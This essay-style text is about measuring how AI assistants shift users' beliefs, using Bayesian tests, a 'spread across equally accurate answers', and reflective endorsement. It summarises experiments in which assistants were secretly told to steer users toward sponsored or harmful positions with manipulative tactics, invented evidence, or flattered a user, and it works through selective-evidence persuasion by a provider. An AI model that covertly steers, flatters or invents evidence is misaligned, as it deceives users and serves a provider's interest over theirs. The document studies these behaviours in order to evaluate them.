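Even people who take forecasting seriously fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Random error could explain this only if the forecasts were off by about 8 points on average, and by about 13 points near the middle of the scale. Augenblick and Rabin consider errors that large implausible for their forecasters, though they seem less implausible for someone moving a slider in an online survey. An excess of 20% among an assistant's users would not by itself show that the assistant was at fault, since these forecasters showed the same excess years before such assistants existed.

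How people react also depends on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) gave 500 people clues that pointed to the right answer with a stated probability. People overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones, and the switch came at clues that were right about 64% of the time. They treated the weakest clues as twice as strong as they were. If the same holds for conversations with an assistant, a flimsy anecdote will move users too far and a large clinical trial not far enough, and averaging the two errors could make users look rational.

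Participants in that experiment started at 50%, where excess movement is always zero, so the researchers could detect the errors only because they had set the strength of each clue themselves. For sports betting and stock options, where nobody knows how strong the evidence is, they used the movement test instead. Prices moved too much long before the outcome and too little shortly before it.

The closest evidence for AI comes from the experiment that *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed. In that experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on images.

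Bayes' rule requires smaller changes from people who hold their beliefs firmly, so the researchers asked participants at the start of each task what they would think if the AI's next answer were correct and if it were wrong. As in the reanalysis, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given those replies (slope 0.52). Less strict criteria for excluding inconsistent replies gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49.

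People also carried their impressions from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next one about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because they think a rational person would reset fully between unrelated tasks. That standard seems too strict, since the participants used the same assistant throughout, and a system that makes many mistakes in grammar might well make more mistakes elsewhere. Under Bayes' rule, a person who thinks the tasks are related can carry over some of what she has learned, and the rule doesn't determine how closely related she should think they are.

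These results concern the AI's reliability rather than its claims, and they come from comparing people against a known correct answer, not from the excess-movement test. Akke and colleagues applied that test to the beliefs of five language models choosing chemistry experiments, and found that the models overreacted to new data. None of these studies applied it to people consulting an assistant, and possibly nobody has yet.

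### Is Bayes' rule the right standard?

An evaluator who uses this test makes the value judgment that good belief change means following Bayes' rule. The case for the rule is strong, because someone who can predict which way her own credence will move is failing to use something she already knows. But the rule is hard for people to apply. The woman with the congestion charge would need some idea of how likely the assistant would be to say each thing if the charge worked and if it didn't, which most users have never thought about. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, by Zhao, proposes a different rule for people who learn only that one event is at least as likely as another and have no such expectations about what they will hear.

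Breaking the rule is not always disastrous. *Divisible Updating* describes a family of rules under which people can overreact or underreact to each piece of evidence, so that their beliefs are not a martingale, but still reach the truth eventually if their basic picture of the situation is correct. An evaluator might reasonably forgive such people, although someone who has to choose a medicine this week may have to decide before their beliefs become accurate.

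The standard works especially poorly for judging explanations. A perfect Bayesian would already know every logical consequence of her beliefs, so she would never be only 30% confident in a provable theorem. Real students do have such doubts, and a proof helps them even though it gives them no new evidence about the world.

People can follow Bayes' rule and still hold inaccurate beliefs. Suppose an assistant invents its evidence at random, so that half its users go from 30% to 60% and half drop to 0%. Excess movement is zero, even though the evidence was worthless. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test will not reject someone who reasons correctly from the wrong evidence. They suggest adding the true outcome to the end of the record once it is known. This would expose many such cases, but it requires an answer key.

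### The prosecutor who never lies

Whoever chooses the evidence can steer a listener even when the evidence is genuine and the listener reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with a prosecutor and a judge. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so he convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate but must report the results honestly, as the online introduction *Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) explains.

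The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty. The judge knows these rates, so an incriminating result raises her credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, which is just enough to convict. Any other result proves innocence and lowers her credence to 0. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

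Her beliefs pass every test so far. Average movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Average uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, a drop of 0.06, so there is no excess movement. Her expected Brier score also improves by 0.06. But her verdicts are no more accurate. Before the investigation she wrongly acquitted the 30% of defendants who were guilty, and now she wrongly convicts an equal number who are innocent.

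The company behind a shopping assistant could use the same method. Suppose shoppers are 30% sure that a sponsored phone would suit them best, and will buy it if they become at least 50% sure. The company could sell the phone to 60% of them by choosing which comparisons the assistant runs, even if the assistant reports every result accurately and the phone is the best choice for only 30%.

The test is more likely to detect that someone is hiding evidence. Suppose the prosecutor reports incriminating results and withholds the others, and a trusting judge doesn't treat his silence as evidence. Her credence rises to 0.5 in 60% of cases and stays at 0.3 in the rest, so it averages 0.42 and excess movement is 0.048. An evaluator would notice this over enough unrelated cases. A warier judge would treat silence as a sign of innocence, and her beliefs would pass the test again.

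Someone can therefore update their beliefs coherently and still be steered. The judge made no error in probabilistic reasoning. The prosecutor influenced her by choosing the investigation, and an evaluator can see the effect of that choice only by comparing her verdicts with those she would have reached after a different investigation.

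## Varying the answer to see what users' beliefs depend on

An evaluator can test an AI assistant by changing one thing at a time and checking whether users' beliefs change too. Beliefs should change with the facts, so if a medicine did not interact with grapefruit juice, users should not end up believing that it does. They should stay the same when the evaluator changes only how the assistant words its answer, who the user seems to be, or which product earns the provider a commission.

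An evaluator has to test whether an assistant's answers depend on the facts and also whether they depend on the user or on the provider's interest, because an assistant can do well on one test and badly on the other. If an assistant praises every investment in the same words, its answers don't depend on the user or on the provider's interest, but they don't depend on the facts either. Another assistant might praise only good investments, but praise them more when they pay its provider a commission.

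### Would the belief have been different if the facts had been?

A belief is truth-tracking if it would have been different had the facts been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on this idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In his account, a person knows a claim if four conditions hold:

1. The claim is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were false, she would not believe it.
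4. If circumstances were slightly different but it were still true, she would still believe it.

The last two conditions assume that she forms her belief by the same method. Nozick's example is a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was fine, and she would still believe he was well. She nevertheless knows he is well, because she found out by looking at him, and looking would have shown her if he were ill. For someone who consults an assistant, the method is asking that assistant.

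Accuracy scores cannot distinguish an assistant that describes real trials of grapefruit juice from one that invents a trial and happens to be right. The third condition can, because if the medicine did not interact with the juice, the first assistant would have no trials showing an interaction to describe, but the second would still invent one.

An evaluator can compare similar medicines, since she can't change how a medicine works. Grapefruit juice interacts with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but has no important interaction with pravastatin, a similar drug. If users end up 80% sure of an interaction for simvastatin and 20% sure for pravastatin, the gap is 60 points. If they end up 80% sure for both, the gap is zero, and their beliefs don't depend on whether there is an important interaction.

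She could also give a test copy of the assistant a document altered to reverse a trial's result, and check whether its answer reverses too. A reversal would show only that the answer depends on the document. If the real documents are wrong, users' beliefs will also be wrong.

The main objection to Nozick's account is that it allows people to know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. Suppose an assistant reports real food interactions correctly, but makes one up whenever a medicine has none. It correctly tells a user that her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. If there were no such interaction, it would have made up one with milk, and she would not have believed the claim about grapefruit. She therefore meets the conditions for knowing that her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice, but not for knowing that it interacts with some food, because she would have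 believed the latter even if it were false.

Nozick accepted this consequence, though many philosophers consider it a reason to reject his theory. An evaluator doesn't need a theory of knowledge, but the objection shows how her test can go wrong. If she asks only about grapefruit juice, this assistant will pass. She also has to ask whether the medicine interacts with any food, and include medicines that interact with none.

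### The spread across equally accurate answers

To find out how much beliefs depend on things that should not matter, an evaluator can compare several good answers to the same question:

1. Collect different answers from the assistant, from its competitors and from human writers. Include the kind of answer that would benefit the provider most.
2. Ask independent raters to judge the accuracy of each answer, without telling them who wrote it or which one the assistant normally gives. Keep the answers they find equally accurate.
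3. Randomly assign users to read one of these answers or none, and record their credences afterwards.
4. Report the largest difference between the average credences that any two answers produced.

This difference is the spread across equally accurate answers. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of accurate answers and $\bar{b}_f$ is the average credence of users who received answer $f$, the spread $S$ is

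$$S = \max_{f,\,g \in \mathcal{F}} \left|\bar{b}_f - \bar{b}_g\right|$$

Suppose users ask whether a fund will grow more than a savings account over ten years. Three answers give the same figures for fees and past returns. The first opens with the fees, the second treats fees and returns evenly, and the third opens with the returns. Other users ask whether Venus is hotter than Mercury, which it is. The assistant normally gives the second answer in both cases.

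| | Fund beats savings account | Venus is hotter than Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 50% | 20% |
| First answer | 48% | 89% |
| Second answer (normally given) | 55% | 90% |
| Third answer | 70% | 91% |
| Raw influence of the normal answer | 5 points | 70 points |
| Spread | 22 points | 2 points |

Judged by raw influence, the answer about the fund looks harmless and the answer about Venus looks dangerous, but the spread suggests the opposite. Any accurate answer about Venus leads users to nearly the same belief, while the provider could raise users' confidence in the fund by 15 points just by switching to the third answer, without telling them anything false.

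The spread also gives a minimum error, even without an answer key. All three answers about the fund contain the same figures, so they should lead to the same average credence. No credence is less than 11 points from both 48% and 70%, so at least one group's average must be off by 11 points or more. This reasoning fails if the answers contain different facts, because users who learn different things may reasonably reach different conclusions.

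The spread can also expose the assistant that flattered the man with the supplement. If raters accept both its reply and a fair summary of the trials as accurate, the spread is 70 points, even though the assistant's raw influence was zero. If they reject its reply as inaccurate, the evaluator should report that the assistant's normal answer failed the accuracy check.

The spread is closely related to performative power when the firm can give only accurate answers. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) defines performative power relative to a reference action, such as a search engine's current arrangement of results. In the fund example, if each answer moves everyone equally, performative power is 20 points relative to no answer and 15 relative to the normal answer. Relative to the most cautious answer, it is 22 points, which is the spread.

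The spread can be smaller than performative power because it compares averages. Suppose one answer leaves everyone at 50% and another moves half of users to 20% and half to 80%. Both averages are 50%, so the spread is zero, even though each person's credence would differ by 30 points between the two answers. Evaluators should therefore compare the distributions of credences as well as their averages. As with performative power, the measured figure is only a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner derive a similar lower bound for performative power from the effect of a result's position on clicks, assuming that users do not affect one another. That assumption fails if users discuss the fund with each other.

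Chance also produces some spread. Suppose credences have a standard deviation of 22 points and 100 users read each answer. Three answers with identical effects would then show an average spread of about 3.7 points. The 2-point spread for Venus is smaller than this, and the 22-point spread for the fund is far larger. An evaluator can find the chance level for her own data by shuffling the labels showing who read which answer and recalculating the spread, many times over.

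Apparently nobody has published exactly this test of an AI assistant's influence on beliefs. Wu and colleagues came close. They varied the tone of an AI's responses and found that a moderately confident tone encouraged people to move toward the AI's position, while an unsure tone could move them away. But they didn't ask independent raters whether the versions were equally accurate, and a hedge may imply doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. Several other experiments change one feature of an AI's behaviour and show which features are likely to produce a large spread in users' beliefs.

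### Changing whose interest the assistant serves

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduces PUPPET, a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by AI systems, and reports an experiment on whether users' beliefs depend on an assistant's hidden goal. The 1,035 British and American participants each chose an everyday question about careers, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

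Some versions of the assistant had a secret goal that was harmful to the user, such as steering them toward spending and sponsored products. Others had a secret goal that was beneficial, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. The instructions were otherwise identical, and both sets demanded secrecy and offered a choice of manipulative tactics. Two other versions had no hidden goal and gave balanced advice. Half of the versions also received details of the user's personality, values and circumstances.

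The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gives the average movement for each type of assistant. The last column below converts the results to a common scale. This conversion assumes that the harmful and beneficial goals pulled in opposite directions on the same statement, as the paper's descriptions suggest.

| Hidden goal | Personal details | Movement toward the assistant's goal | Movement toward the harmful side |
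|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| Harmful | Yes | +10.4 | +10.4 |
| Beneficial | No | −2.8 | +2.8 |
| Beneficial | Yes | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Changing only the goal therefore shifted people's final positions by about 7 points without personal details and 10 with them. Shen and colleagues emphasise that people moved much further under harmful goals than under beneficial ones, but acknowledge that this may be because many participants already agreed with the beneficial position and had little room to move. The result does not show that harmful persuasion is inherently easier.

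On average, these four assistants moved people 5.8 points toward the assistants' goals, compared with 1.4 points for the neutral assistants. This comparison is harder to interpret because the neutral assistants had neither a hidden goal nor a list of tactics. Shen and colleagues also did not require the answers to be equally accurate, so some of the movement may have come from false statements. Their experiment shows that beliefs depended on the assistant's goal, but not how much they would still depend on it if every answer had to be accurate.

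Personal details made no significant difference. This is somewhat surprising, since in Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to individuals. But the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect. Among people whose assistant had a harmful goal, the personalised version moved beliefs 0.7 points further, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 5 points.

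Averages could also hide effects that differ from person to person. Across the whole of Shen and colleagues' experiment, individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, although part of that was probably careless answering. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants found an average change of 15.8 points, but that figure combines all the conditions, so it doesn't show that the hidden goals had the same effect with Gemini.

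An assistant can also influence beliefs while helping people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. The others used GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

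At first, GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence. The suggestions affected what people wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a later survey. The researchers did not ask the main survey question immediately after the writing task, to make it less obvious which answer they hoped for.

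GPT-3 is very old, so the experiment is mainly useful for its design. There is no agreed answer to whether social media is good for society, but an evaluator can still measure how much people's opinions depend on which assistant they happened to use. The suggestions also could not track the truth, because GPT-3 would have argued for its assigned side regardless of the evidence.

### Removing the evidence and changing the manner

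*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) varied both the evidence an AI gave against conspiracy theories and the way it presented that evidence. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it. The 1,290 participants in the first of two studies began about 82% sure of their theories on average.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
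|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 points |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly reduced the effect. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead, so the smaller effect may be partly due to those.

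The effects of the five versions with evidence differed by at most 4.7 points. With this many participants, five equally effective versions would have differed by about 4 points by chance. But the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 or 7 points from the standard version, which is more than half of the standard version's effect. The study shows that the AI did not need a friendly framing, long answers or an appearance of neutrality to have a large effect, but these may still make some difference.

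In the second study, which used GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues compared a full conversation with a single message written for the participant. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Most of the effect therefore did not require back-and-forth.

Deference to AI doesn't seem to explain the results either. Across this study and two earlier experiments, arguments from an AI had larger effects on people who trusted AI more. But people with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below average, still moved 10.7 points further than similar people who had an unrelated chat.

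These results are encouraging because people seem to have responded mainly to evidence. But when researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence for conspiracy theories, it made people believe the theories more. If an assistant would offer equally convincing evidence whether or not a claim was true, its users' beliefs would not track the truth, even if they depended on evidence. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the assistant would have given different evidence if the facts had been different.

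### Reordering search results

The search-engine experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues is the closest example of measuring performative power over a restricted set of actions. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged pages of search results before users saw them. It could swap results or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, but it never changed or added content. The extension randomly chose an arrangement for each new query, and the researchers recorded which results people clicked.

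Over five months, 85 participants produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. Swapping the first two results reduced clicks on the original top result from 43% to 24% of queries. Moving it to third place cut its clicks by more than half. On pages that normally had shopping boxes, it received 66% fewer clicks when it was second and below ads and boxes than when it was first on a page without them. In every arrangement, the result shown first received the most clicks on average.

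Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment to inform competition cases such as the European Commission's against Google. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. The experiment measured clicks, not beliefs, and the researchers had contacted the participants personally. But it shows how much a company can influence people by rearranging content, without writing anything false.

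It also shows that outsiders can run such a test without the company's cooperation, while people ask their own everyday questions. An evaluator could use a similar extension to reorder the paragraphs of an assistant's answers. The changes would have to be small, because people may leave if answers get noticeably worse. The European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week for this reason.

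The search researchers assumed that seeing one rearranged page doesn't affect what someone does in later searches. That assumption is much less plausible for beliefs. Someone who reads a glowing account of a fund today will probably remember it when she asks about the fund tomorrow. An evaluator should therefore give each person the same style of answer on a topic throughout the test, rather than choosing a style at random for each question.

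### Who decides which answers are equally accurate?

Even in the search experiment, someone has to judge whether a reordered page is as good as the original. Google's top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there, which suggests that Google's original order was somewhat better.

The same problem is more serious for answers in words, because raters can disagree about whether an answer is accurate even when every sentence in it is true. If they reject the answer that opens with the fund's past returns because it makes the fund sound safer than it is, the spread falls from 22 points to 7, even though the assistant and its users have not changed. So the evaluator should decide which answers to include before measuring any beliefs.

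She also has to decide which differences should not matter. The order of paragraphs should not, but the amount of detail is harder to judge. If one answer cites three good trials and another cites one, users have reason to be more confident after reading the first. A user's identity can matter too. An assistant should give different advice on a medicine to someone who is pregnant, and a fund that suits a 30-year-old may not suit someone about to retire. A good test would change the user's name or political party but keep everything relevant to the question the same.

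One possible reply is that the evaluator can leave these decisions to a panel of people with different views and interests. Suppose nine people rate the three answers about the fund: three bank employees, three consumer advocates and three ordinary savers. This is better than letting the bank choose the answers itself, and any disagreement between the groups is useful information. But the result still depends on the panel's voting rule:

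| Rule for accepting an answer | Answers accepted | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the whole panel | All three | 22 points |
| A majority of savers and a majority of advocates | The two that leave users at 48% and 55% | 7 points |
| A majority of every group | Only the one that leaves users at 55% | 0 points |

In this example, the advocates reject the answer that favours the fund, and the bank employees reject the one that opens with fees. Requiring every group to agree, though it looks fair, leaves only one answer and so gives the assistant a perfect score. Removing an answer cannot increase the spread, so a group that wants the assistant to pass has a reason to reject answers. Evaluators can limit this problem by reporting the spread under both a strict and a lenient rule and by publishing the rejected answers.

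A panel can also agree and be wrong. If no member notices that all three answers leave out a charge for selling the fund early, the spread won't reveal the omission. Adding a financial expert might solve that problem, but someone still has to decide which kinds of expertise and disagreement the panel should represent, since a panel balanced between political parties might include nobody who has lost money on a fund.

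When raters compare answers in pairs, their judgments can also be inconsistent. They may find answer A about as accurate as B, and B about as accurate as C, but A clearly more accurate than C. Rating each answer separately and setting a maximum acceptable difference between ratings avoids this inconsistency, but the evaluator has to choose that maximum.

A mixed panel is still worth using, because it stops the provider from deciding alone what counts as an accurate answer. But it only moves the value judgment to the people who choose its members and rules, so the evaluator should publish those choices with the spread.

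## Asking whether users endorse the change on reflection

An evaluator can ask the people whose beliefs changed whether they endorse the change, instead of asking a panel which answers are acceptable. Users' first impressions are unreliable, since participants in the first conspiracy experiment rated a chatbot's arguments highly while it was misleading them. A person endorses a belief change on reflection if they approve of it after learning how it came about and what the assistant left out. Evaluators don't need to know the correct answer to use this test, so they can apply it even to questions of value, such as whether a congestion charge is fair. But they have to assume that people's considered judgments about their own beliefs deserve respect, even when the beliefs are false.

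### What people would believe after seeing all the evidence

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse under the same conditions. In semi-ideal conditions, the person has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusion. He keeps the conditions modest so that an evaluator could approximate them with real people.

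For a claim that is either true or false, let $b_0$ be a user's credence before the conversation, $b_1$ her credence afterwards, and $q$ the credence she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The conversation misled her if

$$|b_1 - q| > |b_0 - q|$$

Suppose a woman thinks a fund has a 50% chance of beating a savings account. She asks an AI system about it, and the answer, which opens with the fund's past returns, raises her estimate to 70%. If she spent a weekend reading the fund's documents and several independent reviews, she would endorse 55%. The answer therefore moved her from 5 points below the estimate she would endorse to 15 points above it. It misled her, even though every figure in it was correct and it moved her in the right direction.

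Tarsney judges deception by the person's own verdict rather than by the truth because he wants to rule out paternalism. An assistant could hide evidence about side effects to convince people, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Accuracy scoring would count this as a benefit, but by Tarsney's definition it is deceptive if people would have been less confident after seeing all the evidence. He argues that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems should not deceive people for their own good, because somebody, probably the developer or a regulator, would have to decide which deceptions are benign.

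Under this definition, an honest conversation that lowers someone's confidence in a false conspiracy theory from 80% to 30% counts as deceptive if she would still be 80% sure of it after reading everything. The definition also misses the assistant that flattered the man with the supplement, because his belief did not change. An evaluator can catch the second case by reporting the final distance from $q$ as well as the change.

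The definition doesn't depend on what the AI believes or intends, so an honest mistake can count as deception. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such definitions include simple and less dangerous cases along with the strategic ones that worry researchers most. He would reserve "strategic deception" for systems with internal states that work like a belief that the claim is false and a desire for the user to accept it. That distinction matters for predicting what a system will do next, but the broader definition is more useful for measuring what happened to its users, since an assistant can come to flatter users without any such desire.

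Tarsney describes a test that compares people's beliefs before the conversation, after it and under semi-ideal conditions, but considers it unrealistic at scale. Giving 50 people two hours on each of 40 questions would take 4,000 hours. An evaluator could reduce this time by having people who never used the assistant study the evidence and supply the values of $q$, then reusing those values for every model she tests.

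### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

A similar idea comes from research on nudges, which steer people's choices while leaving them free to choose differently. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) examines what this test requires.

It is often simple to tell whether someone endorses a change on reflection. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Jonathan's case is harder because his preference itself changed. He liked talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he is glad to have lost the habit and can't imagine why anyone would do it.

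Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would ask the later Jonathan. They propose that AI systems should influence people only in ways that those people go on to endorse. They write a person's regret as

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\ \theta_T)$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened, including changes in the person's beliefs and preferences, and $\theta_T$ is what she cares about at the end, time $T$. The function is high if she now thinks a readily available alternative would have been better. A system's behaviour is acceptable only if this regret stays within a set limit. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure regret and how long to wait, and acknowledge that both choices involve value judgments.

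### Measuring approval, with an example

An evaluator could turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. Record each user's credence before and after the conversation, and ask how satisfied she is.
2. Tell her what the assistant was trying to achieve, who benefits, and what it left out.
3. Ask for her credence again and, separately, whether she approves of how the assistant influenced it.
4. Wait a month, then repeat both questions.
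5. Report the share who kept the belief, the share who approve of how they got it, and the share who did not return.

A simple rule is to count a user as keeping the belief if her credence is closer to where the conversation left it than to where it began. The two questions need separate answers because a person can keep a belief and still object to how she got it:

| | Approves of how she got the belief | Disapproves |
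|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the belief** | The assistant described real trials of grapefruit juice | The assistant invented a trial, but she has since found real ones |
| **Gives it up** | The assistant honestly reported the best studies, which later work overturned | The assistant cited a forged court record |

Suppose 100 customers ask a bank's assistant about a fund, and it gives them an answer that opens with past returns. Right afterwards, 90% are satisfied. The evaluator then tells them that the bank earns a commission on the fund and that the answer left out a charge for selling early. After learning this, 60% approve of how the assistant influenced them, and a month later 70% approve.

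The satisfaction figure shows that customers liked the conversation, but not that they noticed any steering or would still have liked the conversation had they known about the commission. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users saw some manipulative chatbot behaviours as ordinary help.

The 60% figure is more informative. At least 30 of the 100 customers were satisfied with the conversation but disapproved once they knew more. However, some may have disapproved because they dislike commissions. To check, the evaluator can give the same disclosure, except for the part about what the answer left out, to customers who received a balanced answer that mentioned the charge. If only 65% of them approve, the slanted answer accounts for little of the disapproval.

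The rise to 70% could mean that customers thought it over and decided the assistant had treated them fairly. They may also have forgotten the disclosure, seen the fund go up, or come to defend a purchase they had already made. Or nobody may have changed their mind. If 14 of the 40 customers who disapproved ignored the follow-up survey and everyone else gave the same answer as before, approval would rise to 60 out of 86, or about 70%.

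Even if everyone replied, the totals would not show how many people changed their answers. The number could be as low as 10, or as high as 70 if 40 started approving and 30 stopped. The evaluator should therefore publish how many people changed in each direction. None of the three figures shows whether the fund will outperform the savings account.

### When the influence also produces the approval

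Influence can change the standards by which people judge it. Sunstein's example is Mary, whose employer might automatically enrol her in a cheap health plan with limited cover or an expensive one with fuller cover. She prefers whichever plan she gets and has no interest in switching. If half of the bank's customers got an answer favouring the fund and half got one favouring the savings account, and 70% of each group approved a month later, their approval would give no reason to prefer either answer.

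Sunstein accepts that his test can't determine which of Mary's two plans is better. He still thinks it is useful for ruling out outcomes that people dislike. To choose among the rest, he thinks one has to study people's welfare directly or find out what informed people choose when they decide for themselves. He also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, and the Party would have treated him well if only his later self's judgment counted.

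Disclosure doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an assistant spends weeks convincing a man that personal stories are more reliable than clinical trials, and then recommends a useless supplement. An evaluator then tells him that the assistant left out every trial showing that the supplement doesn't work. He approves of the omission because he no longer thinks trials matter.

The same difficulty appears in Kanwal and Tran's formula, because the system can influence $\theta_T$. The system can keep regret low by doing what the person wants, or by changing what she wants to fit what it did. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints, including one that forbids the system from increasing the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. This constraint would protect the man with the supplement, but an evaluator can apply it only where she has reliable evidence about the facts.

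Another approach limits how far and how fast preferences may move compared with a baseline. Like a measure of raw influence, this limit could penalise a good teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline in education may be a human tutor, so someone still has to decide how much influence is normal.

Reading transcripts for signs of regret has the same problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, treats a user later feeling "talked into" a moral position as a warning sign. Its signs of legitimate change include the user pushing back and feeling clarity or relief about the new view, but someone whom an assistant had thoroughly converted might well feel relieved too.

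An evaluator can look for manufactured approval by randomly assigning users to assistants that argue for opposite sides. If both groups approve equally, their approval is little evidence of which side has the better case. She can also show the conversations and the disclosure to people who never used either assistant. If 70% of users approve but only 30% of outsiders do, the users may have learned something that the outsiders don't know, or the assistant may have changed their standards. Asking both groups for their reasons would help her tell which happened.

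### Earlier self, later self or idealised self?

One response is to choose a different judge. The evaluator could ask people before the conversation what kinds of influence they would accept, or rely on what they would think under better conditions. Each choice makes an assumption about the person:

| Whose judgment counts | What this assumes | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | She already knows what matters to her | She would have rejected a change for the better, as Jonathan might have |
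| Later self | The influence left her judgment intact | The influence also produced her approval |
| Idealised self | She has a stable view that information and time would reveal | Her view depends on how someone presents the information |

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that a person has one settled view of a choice after making it. In Sunstein's example, Thomas is unsure about an operation and agrees to it after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. Sugden adds that shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on the context, so we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in.

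Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein need an idealised self, with "latent" preferences that stay the same however the options are presented. He considers such preferences "psychologically ungrounded". Sunstein thinks it is often reasonable to assume that people have goals of their own that bias or missing information keeps them from reaching.

Both can be right about different cases. Luke wants to take his medicine however anyone describes it, while Thomas may have no settled preference. To tell which kind of case she has, an evaluator can write two accurate disclosures that present the same facts in a different order, then compare how many users approve after reading each. If 70% approve after one and 40% after the other, neither figure is their considered verdict, and she should report both.

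Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions reduce the problem, because Thomas would see the cases for and against the operation, but they don't remove it, since he still has to read one of them first. They also cover only public information. If the bank has kept the charge for selling early out of its published documents, even a customer who has read everything public won't know about it. The disclosure in step 2 should therefore include relevant facts that only the provider knows.

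The philosopher John Christman proposed looking at the history of a preference as well as the person's present attitude to it. In his 1991 paper *Autonomy and Personal History*, he counts a desire as a person's own if she did not resist how it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

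Applied to beliefs, this means that Jonathan's approval counts as long as the warnings left him able to think clearly about the risks, and that the approval of the man with the supplement doesn't count if the assistant damaged his ability to weigh evidence. This improves on asking only what each man thinks now, but the evaluator needs a way to detect such damage without relying on the man's approval. She could ask each man to give the best argument against his view, or to judge a trial of an unrelated medicine, and compare his answers with those of similar people who had not used the assistant.

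Another option is to require approval from every version of the person. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a rule from Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Doing nothing always meets this condition, so they expect the rule to recommend it often. A tutor following the rule might never teach anything a student could come to regret learning.

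### What people want before anyone influences them

An evaluator can fairly easily record what standards users held before the change by asking people what they want from an AI in general. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from an existing survey in which people described how an AI should behave. It found that 18% of respondents rejected AI that was "influential". Some of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted the AI to be neutral.

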